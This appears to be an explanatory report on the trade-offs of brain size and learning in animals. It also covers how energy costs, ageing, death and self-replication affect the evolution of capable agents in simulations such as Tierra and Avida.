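A large brain therefore shortened a guppy's life in a safe tank but lengthened a female's life in a stream with a predator. If the fish in the tanks had bred freely, natural selection would probably have favoured small brains, since small-brained fish lived longer and had more young. A programmer who removes predators from a simulation might likewise remove the main benefit of a larger brain but leave its costs. She would then have to score agents on intelligence directly or find some other way for intelligence to help them leave copies.

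### Are large-brained guppies more intelligent?

The team selected guppies for brain size, so these are costs of intelligence only if larger brains make guppies more intelligent. In the original experiment, the researchers placed a card with two symbols on one side of a female's tank and a card with four on the other. They always put food beside the same number of symbols. Then they showed her the cards without food and recorded which side she swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones.

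The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe argued that better learning might not be the reason the large-brained fish did better. Perhaps the small-brained fish had not eaten during training and so had nothing to learn from. The large-brained fish might have had an inborn preference for one number of symbols, paid more attention to visual cues, or been hungrier because their brains used more energy.

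Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no food outside the training and test sessions, so all of them must have eaten there, which answers the first objection well. Their replies about preference and hunger are weaker because both rely on finding no significant difference in small samples, which could easily miss a modest effect. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference linked to brain size (p = 0.192), and a feeding test with a sample of 24 found no significant difference in appetite (p = 0.176).

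Later tests mostly support the claim that larger brains help. Large-brained males learned their way through a maze to reach females faster than small-brained males did. The most demanding test gave a mixed result. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 females to push aside a coloured disc to get food. The fish could move only one of two discs, either the red or the yellow. After 30 trials the researchers switched the colours, and they repeated this until they had made ten switches. An animal that learns the general rule (if the usual colour stops working, try the other one) should adjust faster with each switch.

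Both large-brained and small-brained fish made more mistakes as the ten switches went on, and the two groups did not differ in how their performance changed (p = 0.68). Because neither group learned the general rule, the test can't show which is better at learning it.

The same experiment did find differences in simpler abilities. Large-brained females learned each new colour faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch. Boussard and colleagues interpret these mistakes as a sign of better memory, since a fish that remembers the old colour well will go straight to it. This interpretation is reasonable because both groups had reached the same level by the end of the previous round. The researchers conclude that a larger brain improves a guppy's existing abilities without adding new ones. They suggest that more advanced learning would require larger changes, perhaps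 in the telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain.

In guppies, then, brain size is a usable but imperfect measure of intelligence. It is less clear how far the drawbacks of a larger brain extend to other species. Leslie Aiello, one of the anthropologists who proposed that large brains evolved in exchange for a smaller gut, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". She wanted to see similar experiments in other animals, especially mammals such as mice.

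### Flies and wasps bred for learning

Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki avoided the argument about brain size by breeding fruit flies for learning itself. They gave the flies two surfaces to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice, and added quinine to one. Quinine tastes bitter but has no smell, so a fly had to land and taste it to find out which fruit to avoid. Three hours later they offered both fruits again without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. They switched which fruit was bitter each generation, so the flies couldn't succeed over the long run by evolving an inborn preference for either fruit.

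The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within about two dozen generations, all the selected populations showed a strong learned preference. They also remembered for longer and were better at avoiding a smell that the researchers had paired with violent shaking. The researchers had not selected for this avoidance, so the breeding had improved a fairly general ability to learn from bad experiences.

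The flies bred for learning had shorter lives and larvae that competed less well for food. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that their lives were 15 per cent shorter on average than those of unselected flies, while Kawecki gives 15 per cent for females and 10 per cent for males. To test the larvae, the researchers put eggs from each population in a separate vial with eggs from a white-eyed strain and too little food for all of them. Unselected flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, compared with about 55 per cent for flies bred for learning.

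The trade-offs also worked in reverse. Flies that other researchers had bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young, and flies bred to survive on very poor food were also worse at learning. Lande's equation predicts this when two traits have a negative genetic covariance.

But the flies bred for learning developed as quickly as the others, grew to a similar size and laid as many eggs when young. Two further experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitoids, insects whose young grow inside fly larvae and kill them. Better learning therefore does not have to take resources from every other trait.

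Kawecki adds that wild flies rarely live long enough to show signs of ageing, so the link between learning and lifespan may hardly matter in nature. Competition among larvae probably matters much more. If he is right, abolishing ageing would do little to help wild flies evolve better learning, whereas giving their larvae unlimited food might do a lot.

*What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) found much smaller costs in *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. The researchers let females feed on pupae on either blue or yellow paper and tested a day later whether they preferred that colour. They bred four lines from wasps that learned well and four control lines from wasps chosen at random. After ten generations, the selected lines' score had risen from 23 to 34, on a scale where zero means no learned preference and 100 a perfect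 one.

The selected wasps had as much body fat, as many mature eggs and as many offspring as the controls. An earlier study of the same lines found no difference in brain size either, so these wasps evolved faster learning without a larger brain. The researchers also found no sign that better memory after one day came at the expense of memory after several days.

The evidence that selection didn't shorten the wasps' lives is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers report no significant difference in lifespan, but the selected wasps survived slightly less well throughout, and a simple comparison only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Their best estimate is that the selected wasps' death rate was 22 per cent higher than the controls', with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher. The experiment therefore can't rule out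 a reduction in lifespan as large as the one in flies.

Scores after selection ended also gave weak evidence that learning well has a disadvantage. The researchers stopped selecting some lines after generation 10 and selected others only once every six or seven generations. By generation 32, the lines no longer under selection scored lower than the occasionally selected lines, though still well above the controls. Liefting and colleagues infer from this that the ability was slowly fading, and that good learners must therefore be at some small disadvantage. But scores varied too much between generations for them to compare generation 32 directly with generation 10, and part of the gap may have opened because the occasionally selected lines kept improving.

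An ability can put an animal in danger even if it uses no extra energy. For *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues raised pheasant chicks in captivity, tested how fast they could learn and then reverse an association, and released them into the English countryside. Of the 154 birds analysed, those slower to reverse the association were more likely to survive to four months old. These birds also explored less in a separate test, so they may have met fewer predators. The correlation doesn't prove that fast reversal makes pheasants less likely to survive, but it suggests that natural selection sometimes works against a trait that would raise an animal's score on an intelligence test.

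### Simulated agents that pay for larger networks

Experimenters can run simulated evolution with and without a penalty for larger networks, but no breeder can produce a fish whose brain tissue needs no resources.

*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) tests two ideas about brain size. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, animals evolved large brains because these help them cope with changing conditions, so brains should be larger where seasons vary more. Under the expensive brain hypothesis, a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy or uses less for something else, so brains should be smaller in seasonal environments where food becomes scarce.

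Each simulated agent lived on a 20-by-20 grid containing ten edible items and ten poisonous ones, which it could tell apart by colour. It saw the 9-by-9 patch around it and could move or eat. Each episode lasted 100 steps and was divided into one to four seasons, and the colours of food and poison changed each season.

The experiment combined evolution with learning during each agent's lifetime. Each run had 150 agents, and each agent practised for 1,000 episodes, adjusting the strengths of its network's connections by trial and error. The program then tested each agent on 100 more episodes and chose the best 15 as parents. Their offspring inherited mutated copies of the networks the parents had before practice, so they inherited nothing the parents had learned. This continued for 400 generations, and the researchers ran every version of the experiment 20 times.

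An agent's fitness was its average score per episode, which amounts to

fitness = F − P − E

where F is the number of edible items it ate, P is the number of poisonous items and E is the energy it used. In one version of the experiment E was always 1. In the other it was

E = N/254

where N is the size of the agent's network, counted as its connections plus all its nodes except the inputs, and 254 is the size that every network started with. Doubling the network therefore cost an agent one extra item of food per episode. Agents lived through all 100 steps however much energy they used. An earlier study had let agents die when their energy ran out, which gave those without energy costs more time to forage and made the comparison unfair.

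The table compares the best agents from the two versions. "Free" means energy use stayed constant regardless of network size. Researchers usually treat a difference as real when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Seasons | Food eaten minus poison eaten | Network size | Structural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant difference (p = 0.27) | Larger when free (p = 0.01) | Higher when free (p = 0.03) |
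| 2 | No significant difference (p = 0.54) | Larger when free (p = 0.01) | Higher when free (p = 0.04) |
| 3 | No significant difference (p = 0.30) | Larger when free (p < 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.06) |
| 4 | No significant difference (p = 0.56) | Larger when free (p < 0.01) | Higher when free (p < 0.01) |

Networks grew larger when a larger network didn't use more energy, but the agents did not forage detectably better. With 20 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Still, if removing the energy constraint were enough to produce more capable agents, some sign of it should have appeared in at least one of the four environments.

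The extra growth may have come from the way the program mutated networks. Mutations added nodes with a probability of 0.5 but never deleted them directly, although a node could still disappear if it lost its connections, so networks could grow even when growth gave the agent no advantage. To see what mutation did without selection for foraging, the researchers also ran evolution with random fitness scores. Those networks did not shrink over the generations as some of the foragers' networks had, and the researchers had to add a penalty on size to get small ones. In the main experiment, penalizing size seems to have removed parts of the network that did little for the agent.

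The random runs also help to explain the last column of the table. Heesom-Green and colleagues rated a network's structure as highly complex if it balanced modularity with how easily signals can travel across the whole network. A modular network has clusters of nodes with many connections inside them and few between them. Networks evolved with random scores were about as complex for their size as networks evolved to forage. The greater complexity of the "free" networks was therefore probably a by-product of their size and had little to do with foraging.

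### What the seasons showed

When there was no penalty for size, the number of seasons made no significant difference to the size of the networks. When larger networks were penalized, more seasons led to smaller networks. In the four-season environment, the average network grew for about 150 generations and then shrank. Agents there also ate about 3.6 fewer items per episode, net of poison, than agents in the one-season environment. In the researchers' statistical model, each item was associated with 14.5 units of network size, so this difference would account for a network about 52 units smaller.

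Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that the results support the expensive brain hypothesis and contradict the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Studies of frogs, marsupials and some primates have also found smaller brains in more seasonal places. But the simulation is weaker evidence for either conclusion than it first appears.

Under the expensive brain hypothesis, an animal that finds little food cannot sustain a large brain. These agents could sustain a network of any size because they never ran out of energy. A network of 508 units reduced an agent's score by two points per episode, whether the agent had eaten three items or thirty. If every agent had eaten less by the same amount, their ranking would not have changed, so scarcity by itself could not favour smaller networks. Perhaps extra connections improved foraging less in the environments with more seasons, so the benefit outweighed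 the penalty less often.

The experiment also gave agents little use for a cognitive buffer. Four colours meant food and four meant poison throughout a run, and each season used a different pair. An agent could do well by learning what each colour meant, without noticing that the season had changed. Unlike the guppies, it never had to reverse what it had learned. The seasons also came in the same order in every episode. A fairer test would change the meaning of a colour at unpredictable times during an agent's life.

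Such a test would also need a network with memory. These agents had feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back, so they could not remember what they had seen or eaten a few steps earlier. Practice changed the strengths of their connections, but within the test episodes they responded only to what was in view. Extra nodes might be much more useful to an agent that could remember recent events. The researchers say they are now testing networks with memory.

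Removing the energy penalty for larger networks eliminates a reason for them to stay small, but does not itself make agents more capable. Agents become more capable if larger networks help them score higher, and size evidently helped little in this foraging task. A programmer trying to evolve intelligence has to supply tasks that small networks cannot solve. She should judge progress by performance on those tasks, since a large network may consist mostly of parts that mutations added without improving performance.

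### When a cost helps

Penalising connections can even help networks evolve. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks to recognise patterns on a small artificial retina. A network had to judge, for example, whether the left and right halves of the retina both contained a certain kind of pattern. In some runs the researchers selected only for correct answers, and in others they also penalised connections.

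The runs with a connection cost produced more modular networks, which adapted faster when the researchers changed the task. The retina task suits a modular design because a network can examine each half of the retina separately and combine the two answers. If each half has its own cluster of nodes, a mutation that improves how the network handles the left side is less likely to disrupt the right than it would be in a densely interconnected network.

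This result can be consistent with the foraging experiment, where penalizing size made networks less complex. The complexity score there combined modularity with ease of communication, so it could fall without the networks becoming less modular. The tasks also differed, since the retina task divides naturally into two parts and foraging on a small grid has no such obvious division.

An animal needs food to maintain its brain, and in guppies and flies the brain's demands also seem to shorten life. A programmer can remove both burdens from a simulated agent and still impose a small penalty for connections. The penalty would have to be low enough that an agent with a larger network still has an advantage whenever the extra connections let it solve more problems.

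## Removing ageing and death

Guppies bred for larger brains died younger, and so did fruit flies bred for learning. A programmer can avoid this by leaving wear out of the simulation, but "no ageing" can mean either that an agent lives longer, with more time to learn and to use what it has learned, or that it never has to leave the population and can keep producing offspring for as long as the program runs. A programmer can set these separately. One agent could live for a million steps and then be deleted, while another could be tested for ten seconds and remain a parent for the rest of the run.

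### What a longer life is worth to a learner

Suppose that learning a skill costs an agent c now, perhaps in food it fails to gather while practising, and brings in b in every later period that it survives. If it survives each period with probability s, it has a chance s of collecting the first b, s² of collecting the second, and so on. The expected return is

b(s + s² + s³ + …) = b·s/(1 − s)

and learning pays when this exceeds c. With s = 0.5, the return is 1 × b, so the skill has to repay its whole cost in one period's benefit. With s = 0.9 the return is 9 × b. A skill that costs 5 and brings in 1 per period is a waste for the first agent and a bargain for the second.

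The formula holds only if the skill stays useful. If the skill has a 50 per cent chance of becoming useless in each period, even an immortal agent can expect a return of only 1 × b, the same as a mortal agent with s = 0.5 and a skill that lasts. Removing death therefore does little to favour learning when the world changes that fast.

Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, tested how lifespan affects evolving neural networks. Their agents lived for either 50 or 500 steps. An agent could spend the first part of its life learning, by sampling foods and correcting its predictions of their quality. It spent the rest choosing among five items at a time. Agents inherited their networks and the number of steps they spent learning. Each learning step took 2 per cent of a short life and 0.2 per cent of a long one.

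Learning evolved less often in the short-lived populations, especially when the environment changed rarely or slightly enough for inherited preferences to keep up. Where it did evolve, short-lived agents spent fewer steps on it and chose worse food. Even the long-lived agents typically evolved to spend only about 17 of their 500 steps learning when food quality changed every generation. A longer life would have given them more time to eat but little more to learn, because the task was too simple.

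Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found a similar threshold in networks they trained rather than evolved. Each network repeatedly chose between a safe option, whose payoff was always 0, and a risky one, whose average payoff changed from one life to the next. Across lives the risky option averaged −1, so trying it usually lost something, but in some lives it was the better choice. Suppose its average payoff has a standard deviation of 1 and a single try reveals it. By their formula, the try loses 1 on average and the knowledge gains about 0.083 on each later choice, so exploring is worthwhile only in lives of at least 14 choices. In practice payoffs were noisy and learning took longer. The trained networks behaved much as the theory predicted: some explored and learned, while others always took the safe option, even in lives where it was the worse one.

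Lange and Sprekeler also trained networks to find rewards in a small maze. Networks with short lives kept returning to a small reward that was always in the same place, while those with longer lives searched for larger rewards whose location varied. Networks given a longer or shorter life than they had trained for earned less per step than networks trained for the new lifespan. So a programmer can't expect to get good learners by evolving short-lived agents and switching off death at the end, because the agents need long lives while they are evolving.

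A long life can also weaken selection for learning quickly. *Need for speed* (Liedtke and Fromhage, 2019) simulated foragers that could collect some foods only after practice, and faster learners had fewer offspring for the same amount of food. Learning speed peaked when life was just long enough to master a food and then gather enough of it to make up for the lost offspring. It fell when lives were longer, because slow learners could then master the food too. A second, harder food produced a second peak at a longer lifespan. Liedtke and Fromhage still expect long life and fast learning to go together when a longer life brings additional challenges. This supports Legg's proposal to keep adding harder problems, since otherwise a longer life mostly reduces the disadvantage of learning slowly.

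The programmer can also reduce c directly. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), each agent lives for 100 episodes but only the last 50 count towards its fitness, so its early mistakes are not penalised. Heesom-Green and colleagues likewise gave their agents 1,000 episodes of unscored practice. A young animal, by contrast, may starve while it learns. A lower penalty for learning can also make lifespan matter less. *The importance of life history and population regulation* describes a simulation in which longer-lived agents relied more on learning for themselves and less on copying others. Cutting the penalty for individual learning from 5 per cent to 1 per cent largely removed that effect.

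However, an agent with no body to wear out can still get worse at learning with age. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reviews evidence that a network trained on a sequence of tasks learns each new one less well than a fresh network would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity and disagree about its causes. Switching off bodily wear does not prevent it. Replacing the old network with an untrained one would prevent it, but would also discard everything the old one had learned.

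### Why animals age

Natural selection has less effect on what happens late in life. If accidents and predators kill 10 per cent of a population every year, only about 12 per cent of animals reach the age of 20, so a mutation that does its damage at 20 harms few of its carriers. The biologist Peter Medawar recognised this over 60 years ago, and W. D. Hamilton later modelled mathematically how the force of selection declines with age.

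*Can aging be programmed?* (Kowald and Kirkwood, 2016) describes three explanations of ageing that build on this decline. Harmful mutations that act late in life accumulate because selection removes them only slowly. Some genes spread because they help young animals, even though they harm old ones. Under Kirkwood's disposable soma theory ("soma" means the body), energy spent on repair is not available for growth and breeding. In mathematical models of this trade-off, the amount of repair that maximises fitness is always less than the amount that would prevent ageing.

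These theories have gaps. The review *The evolution of ageing* notes that in some social species long life and high fertility go together instead of trading off. The classic models also concentrate on genes that act late, so *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age* (Bega and Hadany, 2026) extends Hamilton's model to damage that builds up throughout life.

A simulated agent whose parts never wear out has nothing to repair, so the trade-off in the disposable soma theory disappears. But mutations that act late in life could still build up. *AEGIS*, a program for simulating how life histories evolve, began with a population whose death rate and fertility were the same at every age. After the population evolved, its death rate rose with age and its fertility fell. So if a programmer relies on implicit fitness and her genomes contain genes that act at particular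 ages, she could remove ageing and find that it evolves again. An agent that uses the same inherited network throughout its life has no such genes.

### Discarding the worst or the oldest

A population of fixed size has to lose a member whenever it gains one. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, compared two ways of choosing which one. They were evolving designs for neural networks that classify images. The program started with 100 random designs, trained and scored each of them, and then repeated these steps:

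1. Draw 25 designs at random from the population.
2. Take the highest-scoring one as the parent.
3. Copy it, usually with one random change.
4. Train the new network, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
5. Discard one design.

In the standard version, step 5 discards the worst of the 25 designs drawn. In the ageing version, it discards the oldest design in the whole population, however good it is, so every design lasts for exactly 100 rounds. Designs do not deteriorate with age, so against the same competition a design is as likely to become a parent in its last round as in its first. The program records every design it has tested and returns the best one at the end, so discarding a good design from the population does not lose it.

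The researchers tried both versions in five settings, which combined different sets of images with different ranges of possible designs. The ageing version reached a significantly higher average accuracy in all but one, where the runs were extremely short because training took so much computing power. In the two settings with the widest range of designs, every run with ageing beat every run without it. The paper plots the differences in accuracy but doesn't state their average size. One full-scale run with ageing also beat two without it, which is encouraging, but three runs are too few to establish much.

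Real and colleagues suspect that ageing helps because some designs score well by luck. Training involves chance, so the same design can score differently each time, and the program scores each network only once. In the standard version, a design with a lucky top score is almost never the worst of the 25 designs in a draw, so it can stay for the whole run. It has about a 22 per cent chance of appearing in each draw, and it becomes the parent whenever it does. Over a full-scale run of 20,000 designs, it could produce around 4,400 offspring if nothing beat its score. In the ageing version, it would produce about 22 before the program discarded it. Its offspring would be trained and scored separately, so the design would survive only if its copies kept scoring well.

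To check this idea, the researchers built a toy problem in which the only difficulty was random error in the scores. The versions with and without ageing did about equally well when the problem was small, and ageing did better as the problem grew. They call this circumstantial evidence, which seems right. If luck is the main difficulty, retesting old designs and keeping those that still score well should also help, but that would require extra training runs. The ageing version already retests a design as part of producing offspring.

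Age limits may help even when scores involve no luck. Burkhardt and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Death in Genetic Algorithms*, evolved routes through 100 cities and scored each route by its length, with shorter routes scoring better. They ran each version of the algorithm 100 times, with a population of 30 routes and up to 20,000 generations.

| Which routes leave the population | Average length of best route |
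|---|---|
| All of them, every generation | 2,617.76 |
| All except the best one | 942.83 |
| The least fit | 836.50 |
| The least fit, plus routes over 25 generations old | 817.31 |

A route has the same length every time the program measures it, so the age limit cannot be helping here by removing lucky scores. The researchers think it helps the population leave local optima. The improvement was only 2.3 per cent, and they chose the limit of 25 by trying many values on the same map used for the comparison. A gradual loss of fitness with age, which is closer to bodily decay, shortened the average route by just 0.2 per cent, though the program reached its best route sooner.

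In the version in the first row, which did poorly, almost every route had offspring, whether it was good or bad, so there was hardly any selection. Its result therefore doesn't show that replacing everyone at once is a bad idea. Heesom-Green and colleagues replaced 148 of their 150 agents in every generation, kept the two fittest unchanged, and let only the best 15 breed. High turnover can work if the program still selects strongly among parents and keeps the best of them.

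Burkhardt and Yampolskiy set the age limits in their experiment themselves, so their results don't prove their conclusion that death is an evolved characteristic. The experiment shows that an age limit can be useful to an engineer, but not that natural selection would produce one.

### Giving newcomers time

New designs also rarely become established in a population without ageing. *Layered TPOT* (2018) explains that once a population has settled on a good local optimum, a new individual is unlikely to be competitive, so selection removes it before its descendants can improve. A promising new design can therefore lose to a mediocre one that has had many more generations of refinement.

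In 2006 the computer scientist Gregory Hornby proposed a solution called the Age-Layered Population Structure, or ALPS. It divides the population into layers by age, and individuals compete only within their layer. The program regularly refills the youngest layer with random individuals. *Steel Phase Kinetics Modeling using Symbolic Regression* (2022) used the method to find equations describing changes in steel, with 16 layers of 200 individuals each. Parents could come from the same layer or the next younger one.

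Age in ALPS measures how long a line of descent has been evolving. A newborn's age is its older parent's age plus one, so the child of an old line does not compete against beginners. But in the ageing version tested by Real and colleagues, every newborn starts at zero and the program removes individuals because they are old. ALPS uses age to decide which individuals compete with each other, which gives a new line time to develop without a successful old one having to die.

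Engineers still use both ideas. *ECLIPSE* (2026), a software library for designing scientific instruments, includes ALPS in its default evolutionary algorithm. *Scalable Speed-ups for the SMS-EMOA from a Simple Aging Strategy* (2025) describes a simpler rule for problems with several competing goals. The program cannot remove a new solution until it reaches a set age. After that, the program keeps or removes it on merit, however old it is.

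### Can evolution favour a limited life?

In all these algorithms a programmer imposed the age rule. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, let lifespan evolve. Their simulated organisms lived on a grid where food grew back from neighbouring squares. In each step an organism might exhaust the food in its square and die, leaving the square empty. It might also die because of an inherited tendency, leaving the food behind. Selection consistently favoured some inherited tendency to die.

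The researchers then introduced single invaders into established populations. In one typical setting, an invader whose descendants could evolve a limited lifespan took over a population of immortals in about 2.5 per cent of trials. An immortal invader, which had no advantage over the residents, did so in about 0.002 per cent. In several million trials, immortals never took over a population with limited lifespans.

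Longer-lived mutants often did better at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations. But they used up the food around them, leaving their descendants in depleted areas. Shorter-lived organisms left food for their offspring. The advantage of a shorter life therefore depends on food that can run out locally and on offspring that stay near their parents. When offspring could spread across most of the grid, limited lifespans did not evolve. Adding deaths from outside causes such as predators reduced the inherited death rate, because those deaths left food behind too.

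A programmer who scores agents separately, each with its own supply of food, does not have this problem. Removing death from old age could be more serious in a shared world with implicit fitness. When food grew back most slowly, Werfel and colleagues could not keep immortal populations alive even on a grid of four million squares, although populations with limited lifespans survived. Starvation can still remove some agents. In the artificial world of *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), parents live alongside their offspring, and agents use energy to exist, think and act, which they replace by eating grass. But an agent starves only after eating what food it could find, so starvation may not prevent the overgrazing that made limited lifespans an advantage.

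Most biologists doubt that natural selection favours ageing for its own sake. Kowald and Kirkwood examined several proposals that it does and found serious flaws in each. One was that shorter lives help a species to adapt by speeding up the turnover of generations. They tested this by simulating agents that inherited a maximum lifespan, initially 20, 50 or 100 years. Maximum lifespan rose from each starting value under every combination of settings they tried. Their agents moved, mated and died but had no food to exhaust, so this result does not refute the mechanism that Werfel and colleagues found. The disagreement continues, and selection also favours ageing under some conditions in other models, including the one in *A scenario for an evolutionary selection of ageing* (Roget, Macmurray and colleagues, 2024).

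Kowald and Kirkwood also argue that killing the old would slow adaptation, because an animal that has survived many years of danger probably has better genes than average. This seems to conflict with the success of discarding the oldest designs in the image experiment. But unlike the animal, each of those designs was tested only once and kept its score, so an old design may just have been lucky. An age limit should therefore be most useful when a program tests each agent once, and may be wasteful when it keeps testing the survivors.

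Fontana and Kyriazis (2025), in *Evolvable Soma Theory of Ageing*, propose a different benefit. They suggest that evolution tries out new genes late in life, when failures do less harm, and that ageing is the damage from the many that fail. They evolved structures of simulated cells to match a target shape, a dog in the colours of the Belgian flag, and scored how well each one matched. In the simplest version, mutations affected all genes equally, and the average score at the age of reproduction was 0.33. Concentrating mutations in genes that act later raised it to 0.73. The full version of their theory also let the timing of genes' action change and counted performance for some time after reproduction. It reached the same score faster.

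So most of the final improvement came from protecting genes that act early in life, which a programmer could do without making her agents age. The researchers also fixed the lifespan and the pattern of mutation in advance, so the simulation could not test whether evolution would produce ageing. In the full version, the best individuals hardly declined after reproducing. Fontana and Kyriazis suggest that a population of such individuals might stop improving, but they did not test this.

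A programmer therefore has little reason to simulate bodily decay, but she often needs a rule that makes room for new agents. She could let each agent live long enough to learn the hardest task, keep its abilities intact, save a copy if it does well, and then replace it. Replacing an agent mainly loses what it learned. In Heesom-Green and colleagues' experiment, for example, every new agent had to repeat the 1,000 episodes of practice.

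## Removing the work of reproduction

In most of the experiments so far, the program made replacement agents by copying a genome, and the parents did none of the work. In other simulated worlds, agents copy themselves, which changes what selection favours. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, attributes this difference to who does the copying. When the simulator does it, the programmer has to decide what counts as success, and the same standard applies to every agent. The success of an agent that copies itself depends on its surroundings, including the other agents.

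### Programs that only copy themselves

Tierra is a block of computer memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray put a single 80-instruction program in it that could only copy itself. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of memory that long, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program. All the programs take turns on the processor, and when the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them. It generally deletes older programs first, but it deletes a program sooner if that program has made errors. Mutations are random changes to the instructions.

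If every program gets the same amount of processor time, shorter programs have an advantage because they have fewer instructions to copy. *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) reports that programs shrank from 80 instructions to 22 in one night, over 1,500 generations.

*Complex Structures* (Ray, 1995) describes eight runs with a different set of instructions and an ancestor 82 instructions long. The programs that evolved had between 23 and 43 instructions. One with 24 copied itself in 95 processor cycles, compared with 688 for the ancestor. The 43-instruction program used fewer cycles per instruction copied than the 24-instruction one (3.33 instead of 3.96), because it had evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. It copied three instructions before each check for whether it had finished, while the ancestor checked after every instruction. But it still needed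 143 cycles to copy itself, so the shorter, simpler program was faster.

Self-copying does not always favour short programs. When Ray gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, they stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. In one run that favoured large programs, some grew past 23,000. This growth did not make the programs better at anything except copying, because no other ability earned them processor time.

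Programs in Tierra evolved ways to exploit one another. One mutation made a program treat a point in its middle as its end, so its offspring had only 45 instructions and no copying code. Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' code, and the short program reproduced by using a neighbour's copying code. Some hosts evolved resistance to these parasites. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

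Without any help from a programmer, the parasites had stopped doing part of the work of reproduction themselves, which made them simpler. Taylor points out that such relationships could evolve only because Tierra's language lets a program search its neighbours' memory and run the code it finds there.

### Programs rewarded for solving problems

Avida's programs also copy themselves, but they can earn extra processor time by solving logic problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine logic functions that take one or two 32-bit strings as input. The easiest, such as flipping every bit of a string, doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, marks every position where two strings have the same bit, and it multiplied speed by 32. A program could earn each reward once in its life, and the rewards multiplied together, so a program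 that could both flip bits and perform EQU ran 64 times as fast.

The ancestor had 50 instructions. It needed 15 of them to copy itself efficiently, and the other 35 did nothing. Programs received processor time in proportion to their length as well as their rewards, so extra code did not automatically put them at a disadvantage, unlike in Tierra's equal-share runs. Each population had 3,600 programs and ran for as long as the ancestor would have taken to go through almost 16,000 generations.

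The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward and kept everything else the same.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46 per cent) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34 per cent) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

Programs copied themselves in all three versions, so self-copying cannot explain the difference between 23 populations and none. A lack of opportunities cannot explain it either, because the populations rewarded only for EQU tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. With 50 populations, the experiment cannot rule out a success rate of a few per cent when only EQU is rewarded, but it does rule out a rate close to 46 per cent.

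The simpler functions helped because programs could reuse parts of them to perform EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. A program was very unlikely to assemble all 35 by chance, but selection could preserve many of them beforehand because programs already received smaller rewards for the simpler functions.

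These results support Legg's plan to start with trivial problems and add harder ones. They also suggest that the programmer does not need to know exactly which steps lead to the goal. When she leaves out one or two of the easier functions, evolution can usually reach the goal another way, and the drop from 46 to 34 per cent may be due to chance (p = 0.076). However, the designers of this experiment knew that all nine functions could be built from the same basic operation. Nobody has a comparable list of the simple abilities that lead to general intelligence.

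The experiment never removed self-copying, so it does not directly show what would happen if the programmer did the copying, but its results suggest that this would help. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 13 made the program less efficient at copying itself, and selection for copying alone would have tended to eliminate them. If the programmer had copied the programs and scored them only on logic, those mutations would not have had to make up for slower copying.

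### Recombination and MacKay's bound

Avida's programs reproduced asexually in this experiment. Lenski and colleagues suggest that sex might have helped by bringing together functions that had evolved in separate lineages. But sex can also break up combinations of mutations that are useful only together.

The physicist David MacKay estimated how much recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, could speed up evolution. This report takes his 1999 argument from a critical reply in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles, and the fitter half survives.

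Suppose G is 10,000 and the bits start out random. The average individual has 5,000 good bits, and the standard deviation is √G/2, or 50. The fitter half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 40 good bits. Selection also makes the survivors more alike, but recombination produces new differences by giving each child a different mixture of its parents' bits, so the next round can add a similar number.

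Without recombination, the first round gains just as much, but the gains don't last. In a population of 1,000, the descendants of a few of the best starters take over within about ten generations, and further gains then depend on new mutations. MacKay found that the population then gains at most roughly 1 bit per generation, whereas with recombination it can gain on the order of √G bits. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same comparison and adds that sex lets a population maintain more genes against harmful mutation, up to 1/μ² instead of 1/μ, where μ is the mutation rate of each gene. At a rate of one in a thousand, that is up to a million genes instead of a thousand.

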